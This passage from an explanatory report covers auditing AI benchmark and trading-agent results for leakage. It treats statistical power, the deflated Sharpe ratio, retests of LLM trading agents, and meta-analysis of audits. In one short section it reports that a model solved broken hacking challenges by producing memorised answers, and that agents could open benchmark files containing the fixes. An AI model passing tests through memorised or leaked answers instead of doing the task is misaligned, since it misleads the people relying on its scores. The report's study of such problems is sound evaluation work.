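The team could easily run the missing test by adding 100 pages known to contain information from after the cutoff date, including some with wrong dates and some with updated sidebars, and counting how many the audit flags. If the audit caught 95 of them, the null result would be much more convincing, at least for those kinds of leaks. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on search memory, and their check rejected the version with deliberate leaks.

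### Validity, power and then the estimate

An auditor should check whether the audit was valid before looking at how much inflation it found. Zhou and colleagues do this in their own test, rejecting any run that fails a check on the data versions, the memory or the dates, whatever its score.

GLM-4.7's result shows why validity comes first. Its interval for inflation runs from −0.076 to −0.002, so it would pass an equivalence test with any tolerance above zero. But leaks normally improve a score, and Zhang and Stadie interpret a significantly negative estimate as a sign that the control was unsuitable or that the leaked information misled the model. An unsuitable control could also have hidden real inflation, so passing would not be good evidence that GLM-4.7's score is clean.

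If the audit is valid, the auditor should next check whether it had enough power to detect inflation of the size that matters for the claim. An audit with a minimum detectable effect of 14 points is a poor test of a 5-point lead, and a null result from it usually doesn't settle whether inflation explains the lead. The auditor should interpret the estimate only after these two checks. The most useful figure to report is then the upper end of the interval, because it is roughly the largest inflation consistent with the data.

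## Audits of AI trading systems, from data checks to final result

Investors often compare trading strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a risk-free interest rate by how much the returns vary. Trading costs such as fees and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price a trader gets) reduce those returns and can make a strategy lose money even when its predictions are accurate.

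False successes are easy to produce in trading. Analysts can backtest millions of strategies on the same price history, as Bailey and López de Prado (2014) point out in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, and some will do well by luck. A small timing error can also make an unprofitable strategy look profitable. An audit therefore has to check the data, the search for strategies and the final profit separately.

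### From raw data to the final result

Zeng and colleagues went through all these stages in August 2026, using two years of public data on bitcoin perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of bitcoin and never expire. Their first rule required 365 continuous days of complete data, but the longest run was 304.6 days. They disclosed this and revised the rule, making the series on outstanding contracts optional and counting all complete days, continuous or not. Under the revised rule, the data had 727 complete days.

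Relaxing a rule after the data fail it can hide a problem. Here, the looser counting method did not change the result, because without the optional series the data run for about 697 days before the first gap and would also have passed the original 365-day test.

The team used the first 436 days for training, the next 145 for validation and the last 146 as the holdout. They then tested the auditor, a program that rejects trading rules containing any of five known timing errors. These include trading within the price interval that produced the signal and filling a gap with a later value. The auditor caught all 40 rules with planted errors (95% confidence interval 91.2% to 100%) and rejected none of 40 valid rules (0% to 8.8%). Because the team planted only errors that the program looks for, the test confirms that the checks work as written but can't show how often the program would catch an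 error that nobody anticipated.

The next test used the ten price series with no real signal, five made by shuffling blocks of bitcoin data and five synthetic. The full audit lowered the rate of false passes on all ten series and cut the average from 0.291 to 0.0625. A basic check for shifted data cut the average only to 0.248. The size of the drop depends partly on the test's design, because 20 of the 100 rules tried on each series had planted errors, so a search with fewer timing errors would benefit less.

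The team's agent and random search each found 39 qualifying rules among 1,000 valid ones, while a third search method, which breeds new rules from old ones, found 29. The agent took fewer attempts than random search to reach 1,000 valid rules (1,648 against 2,658), but this only means that it proposed fewer invalid or duplicate rules. The 95% interval for both was 19 to 50 qualifying rules per 1,000, so either could still have a moderate advantage.

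Finally, the team combined the qualifying rules into one strategy per search run and tested the strategies once on the holdout data. All 23 strategies they could evaluate made predictions that correlated with later returns. The average correlation ranged from 0.155 to 0.235, depending on the search method, but none of the strategies made money after costs.

The strategies lost money because they traded so often. The main test charged 0.06% in fees and 0.02% in slippage on every purchase or sale. Average turnover for each search method was more than 5,000 times the capital in 146 days. At a combined 0.08%, that much trading would cost over four times the capital if positions stayed the same size. The team also tested each strategy with 20 combinations of fees and slippage, the lowest totaling 0.05%, and all 460 results were losses.

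Holding positions for longer might have rescued some of these strategies, but the team chose not to try this because the holdout would no longer have been unseen data.

The study covers one asset on one exchange, and its holdout period had ended before the team finalized its rules. The search agent was not a language model, so its tie with random search is not evidence about language-model agents.

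### Correcting for the number of strategies tried

Zeng and colleagues gave every search method the same number of tries. An auditor who has only one search to examine can instead correct its best result for the number of tries behind it. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced, compares the best Sharpe ratio with the highest one that luck alone would be expected to produce:

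threshold = standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios tried × luck factor

The luck factor approximates the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution:

luck factor = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The factor is 1.57 for 10 strategies tried, 2.53 for 100 and 3.86 for 10,000. The bar rises with each additional strategy, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

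The deflated Sharpe ratio is the level of confidence that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds this threshold. The full formula adjusts for skewed and extreme returns. When those adjustments are small, it is close to:

deflated Sharpe ratio ≈ Φ((Sharpe ratio − threshold) × √years)

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, August 2026) applied this test to strategies found by language models. GPT-4.1 used a fixed menu of tools to propose 100 strategies for trading shares in large US companies, and the system recorded every strategy it tested. The search could use only data from 2017 to 2021. The record contained 102 trials, including the reference strategies.

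The best strategy bet against recent price movements and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for simply holding the shares. The threshold after 102 trials was 1.21, which gives:

Φ((1.69 − 1.21) × √5) = Φ(1.07) ≈ 0.86

This is below the 0.95 that Gencay requires, and later data supported the caution. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and returned 4.7%, while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

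A deliberately leaky strategy passed the same test easily. Gencay gave it the next day's return as an input, and its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the earlier data and 51.5 on the later data, with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. The correction only tests whether luck could explain a result, so it can't catch a leak that raises returns beyond what luck could produce. If the Sharpe ratios varied as much as in the GPT-4.1 search, even a million trials would raise the threshold only to about 2.3. Testing on later data doesn't reveal the leak either, because the strategy still receives the next day's return.

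The auditor therefore has to keep later information out of the inputs as well as count the trials. Gencay left inputs containing later information off the list the agent could choose from. The model may still remember from training which strategies did well, but that knowledge would normally help its strategies, and they failed anyway.

Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than GPT-4.1. The Sharpe ratio of its best strategy fell from 0.44 on the earlier data to −0.33 on the later data. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 each found a strategy that made money from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but the strategies' deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29.

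Gencay also ran a longer test on 39 exchange-traded funds, which cover shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. The search used data from 2007 to 2016, and the final test covered 2017 to 2025. Gencay calls a strategy certified if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio in the final test is entirely above zero.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2025 | 95% interval | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
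| Hold an S&P 500 fund | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 | +249% |
| Hold all 39 funds | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 | +108% |
| Random weights | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 | +23% |
| Follow price trends | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 | +55% |
| Best strategy found by the agent | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 | −21% |

Only the two passive benchmarks qualified. Their success shows that it is possible to pass the test, but passing doesn't require skill, because a fund that rises with the market can have a Sharpe ratio above zero. A profit on later data isn't proof of skill either, since the random portfolio gained 23%.

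The four-year test on shares was harder to pass. To be certified over four years, a strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of about 0.98 (1.96 ÷ √4). Holding the shares had a ratio of 0.60, so it would have failed too.

### Retesting published trading agents

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two agents with impressive published results, FinMem and FinAgent. Both agents use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. The original tests covered six months and five or six companies.

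Li, Kim and colleagues first repeated the tests on four of those companies from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for trading Tesla shares was 2.68. The new runs gave 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o, still better than the −0.34 from holding the shares. For Microsoft, the published ratio was 1.44 and the new runs gave −0.55 and 0.79, both below the 0.97 from holding the shares. Some of the difference may come from trading costs and other details that the original papers left out.

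The researchers then extended the test to 2004–2024. They chose companies from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including those that later left the stock market. Using today's list would have excluded many of the companies that failed.

With companies picked at random, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. With companies whose shares had recently risen, the figures were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. In paired tests, buying and holding did significantly better than both agents under each of three ways of choosing companies (p = 0.012 or lower). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because an ordinary paired test treats results as independent, but shares tend to rise and fall together.

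The agents also did worse than buying and holding in years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%. This suggests that the long rise in share prices over the test period wasn't the only reason they trailed, though there were few such years. The Sharpe ratio in those years was −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem.

The retest did not remove leakage, since the language models' training data probably included reports of many of these price movements. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that leakage would favour the agents and so can't explain why they lost.

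Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for this leakage directly in *Profit Mirage*. They ran five agents, including FinMem and FinAgent, on GPT-4o, whose stated training cutoff is October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares during the second and third quarters of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

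Market returns were similar in both periods, so they do not explain the drop. The periods could still have differed in other ways, such as which companies led the rise, and the comparison has no clean control.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also tested recall with 2,000 questions about market events and prices from January 2022 to June 2023. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85% on share prices, with full marks for answers within 1% of the actual price and half marks for those within 3%. This is strong evidence that the models had memorised market history.

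In another test, the researchers removed news, replaced price histories and changed other inputs. The agents kept between 69% and 82% of their predictions. The researchers treat this as a sign of memorisation, but an agent that mostly ignores its inputs would also keep most of its predictions. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would help distinguish the two explanations.

*Profit Mirage* overstates its main result by describing returns as falling to "a statistical zero", because a drop of 50% to 72% still leaves a profit. In another of its tests, from July 2024 to June 2025, an agent called HedgeAgents beat buying and holding on all six assets. It gained 16.1% on Apple shares, while holding them lost 3.4%. Some of the paper's researchers had also built HedgeAgents, and the paper presents a new system that beats every rival in the table. One year of results on six well-known assets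 is too little to establish an advantage for either system, but the results contradict the idea that every agent's profit disappears after the cutoff.

Live trading tests agents prospectively, so memorised prices can't help them. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who operate a trading platform, report on two groups of agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded small cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16.2% of the active accounts finished with a profit, though each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

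The second group traded mostly simulated money at live prices from June to August. By late July it had lost $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after them. The team found no sign that either group could predict whether prices would rise or fall. Nearly all the agents used Qwen models, and users' settings largely determined how much risk the agents took, so other models or settings might do better. The team also retracted an earlier finding of a trading advantage because it came from a timestamp error.

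### Measures that look like skill

A poorly chosen measure can make a forecaster look skilled even when no information has leaked into its inputs. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, November 2026) gives several examples. Time-series foundation models learn general patterns from large collections of numerical data, then forecast new series without further training.

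Upadhyay tested five such models on futures contracts for the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 indexes, using four input formats and four horizons from 5 to 120 minutes, for a total of 160 combinations. Upadhyay compared each forecast with the simple prediction that the price would not change. A model passed only if its average error was at least 0.5% lower than that prediction's and the whole 95% interval showed an improvement.

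None of the 160 combinations passed on data from January 2025 to spring 2026, which Upadhyay scored only after finalizing the plan. The best combination's error was 0.7% higher than that of the no-change forecast. Some of the models may have been trained on data from part of that period. A second holdout, from September and October 2026, came after all the models were released, and none of the 120 combinations tested on it passed either.

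The study was preregistered only in a limited sense. Upadhyay hashed the plan and logged it locally, without an outside registry, and didn't keep the earlier versions. The hashes therefore can't be checked against the files they refer to.

Other measures would have made the models look much better. The correlation between predicted and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model because prices usually change very little in half an hour, and the no-change forecast scored even higher.

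A second measure uses later information in its scoring. It ranks a model's forecasts within each day and compares that ranking with the ranking of the actual movements. The model Kronos, which Upadhyay tested separately, scored +0.188 at 30 minutes when ranked within each day, but −0.032 when all days were ranked together. A trivial rule that predicts a return to the recent average price scored +0.348 within days.

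The rule benefits from hindsight about the day's range. Even if a price moves at random, its lowest point in a day can only come before higher prices, and its highest point before lower ones. A rule that predicts a rise whenever the price is low will therefore seem to predict correctly, although nobody could have known at the time that the price had hit the day's low. To confirm this, Upadhyay gave each one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction. The rule still scored +0.331 on average, about 95% of its original score.

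In Upadhyay's tests of forecasts within a single trading day, no model had a rank correlation larger than 0.036 in either direction when all days were ranked together. The bitcoin strategies that Zeng and colleagues tested had average rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.21 over 15 and 60 minutes. Bitcoin may be easier to predict than share indexes, but values that high could also come from a timing error outside the five types that the auditor checks.

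Even a real correlation between forecasts and returns may be of little use for trading. Kronos's daily forecasts for the Nasdaq had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next session's returns (p = 0.015). Trading on them earned $4,682 over 349 sessions, compared with $13,587 for always betting on a rise.

### No advantage shown and no advantage at all

A failed test may mean that a system has no advantage or that the test was too small to detect one. As Gencay puts it, "Non-certification is not non-existence." The amount of evidence for a Sharpe ratio grows only with the square root of time:

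t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

As with tests for inflation, a true t-value of 1.96 gives about a 50% chance of a significant result, and 2.8 gives an 80% chance.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of success | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 87 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

These figures are for showing that a strategy's Sharpe ratio is above zero, before any correction for the number of strategies tried. Showing that the strategy beats the market can take even longer if its lead is small or irregular.

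The five profitable strategies from GPT-4.1's shorter searches have not been shown to have an advantage. Over four years, the 95% interval around a Sharpe ratio of 0.65 runs from about −0.3 to 1.6, so the strategies could be worthless or very good. FinAgent's results in the long retest are similarly uncertain. With companies whose shares had recently risen, its return was an estimated 6.6% higher than its exposure to the market would explain (p = 0.35), which implies an interval of roughly −7% to 20%.

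The stronger claim that a system has no useful advantage needs an equivalence test, with the whole interval below the smallest advantage worth having. Upadhyay's results meet this standard for forecast error, because the entire interval for each of the 160 combinations shows the model doing worse than the no-change forecast.

Upadhyay also estimated the profit from buying whenever a model predicted a rise and selling whenever it predicted a fall. The study found no profitable signal, but the results don't rule one out, because the upper end of the 95% interval was above trading costs in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P 500 ones. The highest upper end was 13.1 index points per trade, against a cost of 0.85.

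Planted signals show how strong a pattern must be for the study to detect it. Upadhyay kept the size of real one-minute returns but made each one more likely to have the same sign as the last. When the sign repeated less than about 60% of the time, even a forecaster given the pattern rarely passed the detection test. When it repeated 80% of the time, that forecaster and a simple regression fitted to the same kind of data both passed all 11 trials on the Nasdaq at five minutes, but one of the foundation models passed only three and another passed none. A foundation model's failure on real prices could therefore mean that it missed a pattern another method would find.

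Some results go further and show that a strategy did worse than the alternative. Gencay tested his own trading system on gold, using rules fixed in advance. From 2017 to 2025, the system lost 13% while gold gained 257%, and the difference in daily returns was significant (p < 0.001). This is good evidence against using the system instead of holding gold in those years, though a system that is often out of the market will usually look bad during a historic boom.

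The losses in the bitcoin holdout are also too large to be explained by the small sample size. Even with the most favourable strategy and costs, the Sharpe ratio was −5.5, about 3.5 standard errors below zero over 146 days. This rules out a profit from those strategies at the holding periods and costs tested. The same predictions might be profitable with less frequent trading, but Zeng and colleagues would need new data to test that.

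## Weighing the findings when few audits exist

Published AI results far outnumber audits. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that collects reported scores, held 101,955 results for 5,816 models in June 2026. Even a thousand audits, each of a different result, would cover about 1% of them. Anyone who uses the other results has to decide how much to infer about them from a few audits.

### How many results have a control for leakage

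Trading research has some of the most detailed counts. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Henry Zhang (2026) surveyed 91 papers on trading with language models. Of these, 75 contained a trading test, and Zhang sorted them by whether the test period came after the main model's training cutoff.

| Test period | Papers |
|---|---|
| Known to come after the cutoff | 24 |
| Known to start before the cutoff | 22 |
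| Impossible to tell from the paper | 29 |

In 51 papers, the test might overlap the training data. Fifty of them lacked what Zhang considered an adequate control: a test after the model's training cutoff, live trading, or a model trained only on text from before the test period. Some of the 50 acknowledged the problem but did nothing about it.

This doesn't mean 98% of the results are inflated. Zhang used only what each paper disclosed and did not look up missing cutoffs, so some of the 29 unclear papers may have used clean test data without reporting it. Of all 75 papers, 21 (28%) had one of the three controls.

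Zhang preregistered the survey by committing the list of papers, the coding rules, five hypotheses and the analysis script to version control before coding any paper. Language models did the coding and had to support each entry with a quotation, and a script checked whether the quotation appeared in the paper. A second, blind coder repeated the work on 18 randomly chosen papers and agreed with the first about leakage on 89% of them. With so few papers, the 95% interval for that agreement runs from about 65% to 99%. Two language models can also misread the same genuine quotation in the same way.

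The papers came from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for trading research in general. Zhang builds and sells research tools in this area, and so has an interest in showing that existing evidence is weak. But the codes and quotations are public, and Zhang reported that three of the five hypotheses had failed. One of those three was that fewer than 10% of papers would say how many strategies they had tried. In fact, 40% gave a count or corrected for it, although in 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a count, the count was of repeat runs with different random seeds.

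*Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 30 trading studies and found better reporting than Zhang's survey did. In the review's June version, 25 studies gave some information about how they separated time periods or kept later data out, and 21 described a held-out test. These totals include partial descriptions. In the study-by-study table, only 12 studies got full marks on the first point and 13 on the second. A held-out period can also fall inside a language model's training data, so the review does not contradict Zhang's survey.

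Yao and Zheng describe their review as targeted, not exhaustive. The second author checked all the codes, but according to Zhang a later version omits the detailed counts until its authors have validated them, so the June figures are provisional.

Model developers rarely publish enough information for outsiders to judge contamination. Three studies have counted how many report train–test overlap, meaning how much of the test data also appears in the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) checked the leading models of 30 developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 releases of models with downloadable weights.

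| Count | Period covered | Adequate information on overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Klyman and colleagues | Results released before September 2024 | 9 of 30 models |
| Wan and colleagues | 2025 | 0 of 13 companies |
| Islam and Zaman | Reports found by August 2026 | 0 of 41 releases |

The 30% and zero figures are based on different standards, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline. In 2024, four of the nine models qualified because their training data were public and anyone could measure the overlap. Islam and Zaman gave no credit for partial reports, such as overlap figures for a few selected benchmarks, and none of the 14 open-source releases they included met their requirement.

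### Updating on one audit

How far one audit should change a reader's mind depends on how often such audits catch real inflation (their sensitivity) and how often they flag a sound score (their false-alarm rate). It also depends on the prior, the reader's estimate before the audit of the chance that the score is materially inflated. Bayes' rule combines the three:

chance after a positive finding = prior × sensitivity ÷ [prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

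Suppose the prior probability that a score is inflated is 30%, and audits flag 60% of inflated scores (the sensitivity) and 10% of sound ones (the false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 scores, 300 would be inflated. Audits would flag 180 of those, along with 70 of the 700 sound scores. A flagged score therefore has a 72% chance of being inflated (180 out of 250).

The audits would clear 750 scores, 120 of them inflated, so a cleared score would still have a 16% chance of being inflated. If the sensitivity were 95%, the audits would miss only 15 inflated scores, and that chance would fall to about 2%.

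| Prior | After a positive finding (60% sensitivity) | After a negative finding (60% sensitivity) | After a negative finding (95% sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 72% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% | 5% |

Many real audits are less sensitive than this. An audit that compares 200 items from before the cutoff with 200 later ones has only about a 17% chance of detecting 5 points of inflation. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative finding would lower a 30% prior probability of inflation only to 27%.

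A high false-alarm rate weakens positive findings in the same way. Zhang and Stadie compared earlier and later questions that should all have been clean, and four of five models showed a significant gap. Five models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, but if the true rate were 80%, a positive result would raise a 30% prior probability of inflation only to 35%, even if the check caught every inflated score.

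The prior is the hardest number to justify. The best basis for it would be audits of randomly chosen scores, though even those would leave a wide range at first. If auditors drew 20 scores at random and found six inflated, the 95% interval for the true share of inflated scores would run from about 12% to 54%. Until someone conducts such audits, showing the result for several priors is more honest than choosing one.

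### Combining several audits

Bayes' rule, as used here, treats inflation as present or absent. To estimate its typical size, researchers can use methods from meta-analysis, which statistically combines separate studies. Medical researchers also often have few studies to combine. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, cite research showing that most meta-analyses in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews, include only two or three studies.

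Suppose three audits of different systems find inflation of 2, 6 and 13 points, each with a standard error of 2. The average is 7. If all three systems have the same true inflation, the differences are due to chance and the standard error of the average is 2/√3, or 1.15. The 95% interval is then 7 ± 1.96 × 1.15, or 4.7 to 9.3.

That assumption, known as a common effect, fits these results badly. The highest and lowest are 11 points apart, almost four times the standard error of the difference between them. The assumption is also implausible because the systems probably had different training data and different access to leaked answers. The same mistake is common in medicine. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not allowed for differences in effect between studies and found potentially moderate or large differences in 26 of them.

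In a random-effects model, each system has its own true inflation. The three results have a variance of 31, and sampling error accounts for 4 of that (the standard error squared). The remaining 27 is the estimated variance between systems, so their true inflation has a standard deviation (τ) of about 5.2 points. The usual random-effects interval runs from 0.7 to 13.3, but it is calculated as if τ were known, and three results are too few to estimate it well.

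The Hartung–Knapp interval allows for that uncertainty. When all the standard errors are equal, it is:

average ± t × standard deviation of the results ÷ √number of audits

For three audits, the value of t from Student's t distribution is 4.30, compared with 1.96 in the usual interval. The standard deviation of the results is 5.57, so the interval is 7 ± 4.30 × 5.57/√3, or about −7 to 21. All three audits found inflation, but together they don't establish that the average inflation across systems like these is above zero.

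*The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) recommends this method because the usual one often produces too many false positives. Some critics find its confidence intervals too wide to be useful. With two studies, the critical t value is 12.7, and *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) calls the resulting intervals "disturbingly wide".

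The Hartung–Knapp interval can also be too narrow, as Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) warn in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*. Suppose the three audits had found 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points, again with standard errors of 2. The common-effect interval would be 3.7 to 8.3, but the Hartung–Knapp interval would be 4.8 to 7.2. It is narrower because its width depends on how much the estimates differ, and three imprecise audits can agree by chance.

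A modified version prevents this by never letting the estimated error fall below the usual method's estimate. For the three similar results, it gives an interval of 1.0 to 11.0. Röver, Knapp and Friede recommend it especially for a few studies of unequal precision, where the original method produces too many false positives. The choice of method can change the conclusion. In their example, a meta-analysis of three genetic studies, the usual and Hartung–Knapp intervals excluded zero but the modified one included it. Jackson and colleagues accept Hartung–Knapp as a possible replacement for the usual method but want researchers to report the usual interval as well.

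### Predicting inflation in the next system

All of these intervals are for the average. A reader with one unaudited score needs a prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new, similar system:

average ± t × √(τ² + standard error of the average²)

With three audits, the most common version of the prediction interval uses a t value of 12.7 and runs from −71 to 85 points, which is too wide to be useful. Using 4.30 instead gives −19 to 33, and 1.96 gives −5 to 19. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the choice of t distribution in the common version has no convincing theoretical basis.

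They also tested the methods on simulated data. The intervals from one method, which uses repeated random sampling, contained the new study's true effect about 95% of the time on average, even with three to five studies. But coverage varied widely between intervals, and someone with a single published interval can't tell how much it covers. In one simulation with five studies, 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the possible true effects, while a few covered only 20% to 60%.

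Bayesian methods add outside information about how much systems are likely to differ. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) suggests priors for τ that rule out absurd values but otherwise constrain it little. In the audit example, a prior that puts τ below about 10 points with 95% probability gives an interval for the average of about 0 to 14 points. Raising that limit to about 20 points widens the interval to −3 to 17.

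These intervals are more useful than −7 to 21, but part of the extra precision comes from the prior. Röver, Bender and colleagues acknowledge that with few studies the prior may largely determine the result, and analysts with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same data. An auditor who uses this method should choose the prior before seeing the results and also report the intervals under a wider prior.

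Sometimes it is better not to combine the audits. Cochrane, the organisation behind the medical database, warns in its handbook that an average can mislead when studies vary a lot, particularly if they disagree about the direction of an effect. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* argues, however, that describing very different studies in words is just as hard as averaging them and may be more subjective. With three audits, a reader can look at all three results, which is usually more informative than the average.

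### Which scores auditors choose

Auditors often start with results that look suspicious. OpenAI began looking for memorised fixes after a model solved tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, after Anthropic reported sudden progress on hacking challenges, the research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had solved some broken tasks by producing memorised answers.

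Auditing the most suspicious scores is a good way to find problems but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are inflated, and auditors check the 50 most suspicious and find that 25 are inflated. Half of the audited scores are inflated, but only 75 of the remaining 950 are, or about 8%. Applying the audited rate to the unaudited scores would overstate how many of them are inflated about sixfold.

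The same selection makes negative findings more reassuring. If a sensitive audit clears the scores that looked most suspicious, the others are probably sound too, as long as suspicion was a good guide. But leaked answers can raise a score gradually, as they did for Soofi S, so the result never looks suspicious. Models with public training data are also easier to audit, so auditors may find more leaks in open models than in closed ones with the same problem.

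Auditors could correct for this by choosing some scores at random and reporting them separately from the suspicious ones.

### Audits that share data or methods

Two audits count as two pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. If the prior chance of inflation is 30% and each audit has 60% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, one negative finding lowers that chance to about 16%, and a second, independent one lowers it to about 8%. If the second audit uses the same questions and the same unsuitable control, it will probably repeat the first one's mistake, and the chance stays close to 16%.

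Zhang and Stadie's null results overlap because all five of their matched-control estimates use GPT-5 as the comparison, so a problem with GPT-5 would affect all of them. Surveys can overlap too. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reviews 18 papers, nine of which are also among the 30 in Yao and Zheng's review. If both reviews criticise those nine papers, each paper should still be counted only once.

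The correction for test items from the same month also works for audits. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, three audits count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. Nobody knows the actual correlation, but an auditor can list the questions, control models and software that the audits have in common.

Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the audits share. If each one understates inflation by 3 points, adding more audits narrows the interval around the wrong number. Cochrane's handbook likewise says that an average of medical trials is correct only if overestimates and underestimates balance out, which it describes as unlikely.

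### Auditors with a stake

Developers have the best access to their own training data, but they also benefit from a clean result. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports a contamination check by the model's own developers, who searched for overlap between the training data and the benchmarks, removed the affected items and scored the model again. On most benchmarks the score changed by no more than 2.5 points, and they concluded that contamination had limited impact. That may be right, but a change of 2.5 points can reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, and on some benchmarks the change was larger.

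An auditor's admission against its own interest counts for more than a finding in its favour. This can be shown by treating the auditor's stake in the result as a change in the audit's error rates. Suppose a developer auditing its own model would find and report only 20% of real inflation, and would raise a false alarm just 2% of the time. If the prior probability of inflation is 30%, a clean report would lower it only to 26%. A report of inflation would raise it to 81%, because the developer would have little reason to publish one unless the problem was real. These error rates are invented, but the asymmetry is general.

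Outside auditors can have the opposite incentive. Cursor, whose sealed rerun lowered several public scores, promotes a rival benchmark, and Henry Zhang's tools produce the kind of records listed as missing in the survey. Their findings may still be right, and readers can trust them more if the auditor set the plan in advance and published enough data for others to repeat the work. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their tests, and that only some allowed outside testing before release.

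### Applying an audit to another system

An audit of one system is evidence about another if the same leak could affect both. In a random-effects model, the strength of that evidence depends on τ, the standard deviation of true inflation across systems. If τ is zero, every system has the same inflation, so one audit's estimate applies to all of them. The larger τ is, the less past audits help predict the next system's inflation.

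An audit's finding that one model could reach the answers applies to other models more readily than its estimate of how much that model's score was inflated. If a coding benchmark's test environment contains the fixes, every agent that can open those files has the same opportunity to use them, but some may do so far more than others. In Cursor's rerun, one model lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and another lost less than one. An auditor could reasonably warn that all scores from the unsealed environment are suspect, but could not subtract the same amount from each.

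A finding of contamination in training transfers best to a new model built from the audited one. The new model usually inherits whatever the first memorised, although later training may weaken the memory. A negative finding transfers less well, because the new model may have trained on additional data that contain the answers. A change of scaffold or search tool also creates new ways for the model to find the answers, even if the model stays the same.

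Developers' documents often don't show whether two releases share their training data. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and gave credit for older information only if the developer stated that it still applied. Across 24 types of information about training, they counted 38 losses of information and 28 gains. The first Llama report listed the model's data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports had no such list. An auditor who cleared the first model would have little basis for extending that result to its successors.

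Readers can account for this uncertainty with a weighted average. Suppose that, after an audit, system A has a 72% chance of having inflated results. If there is a 50% chance that system B's status matches A's, whether inflated or not, and B would otherwise have a 30% chance of inflation, then B's overall chance is 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 30% = 51%.

### Unproven or discounted

One response to the shortage of audits is to treat every unaudited score as unproven. *The Alpha Illusion*, a May 2026 paper that harbourfrontquant discusses in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, argues that the profits reported for trading agents should not count as evidence that the agents are ready for use. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues similarly want developers who publish scores on public tests to release their training data or report its overlap with the test data, just as statisticians report confidence intervals.

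This puts the burden on the developer, who has the data, and avoids inventing a correction that no audit supports. But people have to make decisions before the audits exist. An unproven score can still contain information, and ignoring all such scores would treat a model that got 90% like one that got 20%. Henry Zhang similarly concludes that the survey does not show that the trading strategies fail, only that most published evidence couldn't reveal it if they did.

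Alternatively, a buyer could subtract a typical amount of inflation from the reported score. If audits of similar systems found an average inflation of 7 points, the buyer could treat an unaudited 80% as 73%. This is probably more accurate than making no correction, unless the audited systems were chosen because they looked suspicious. In that case, the discount is likely to be too large for other systems.

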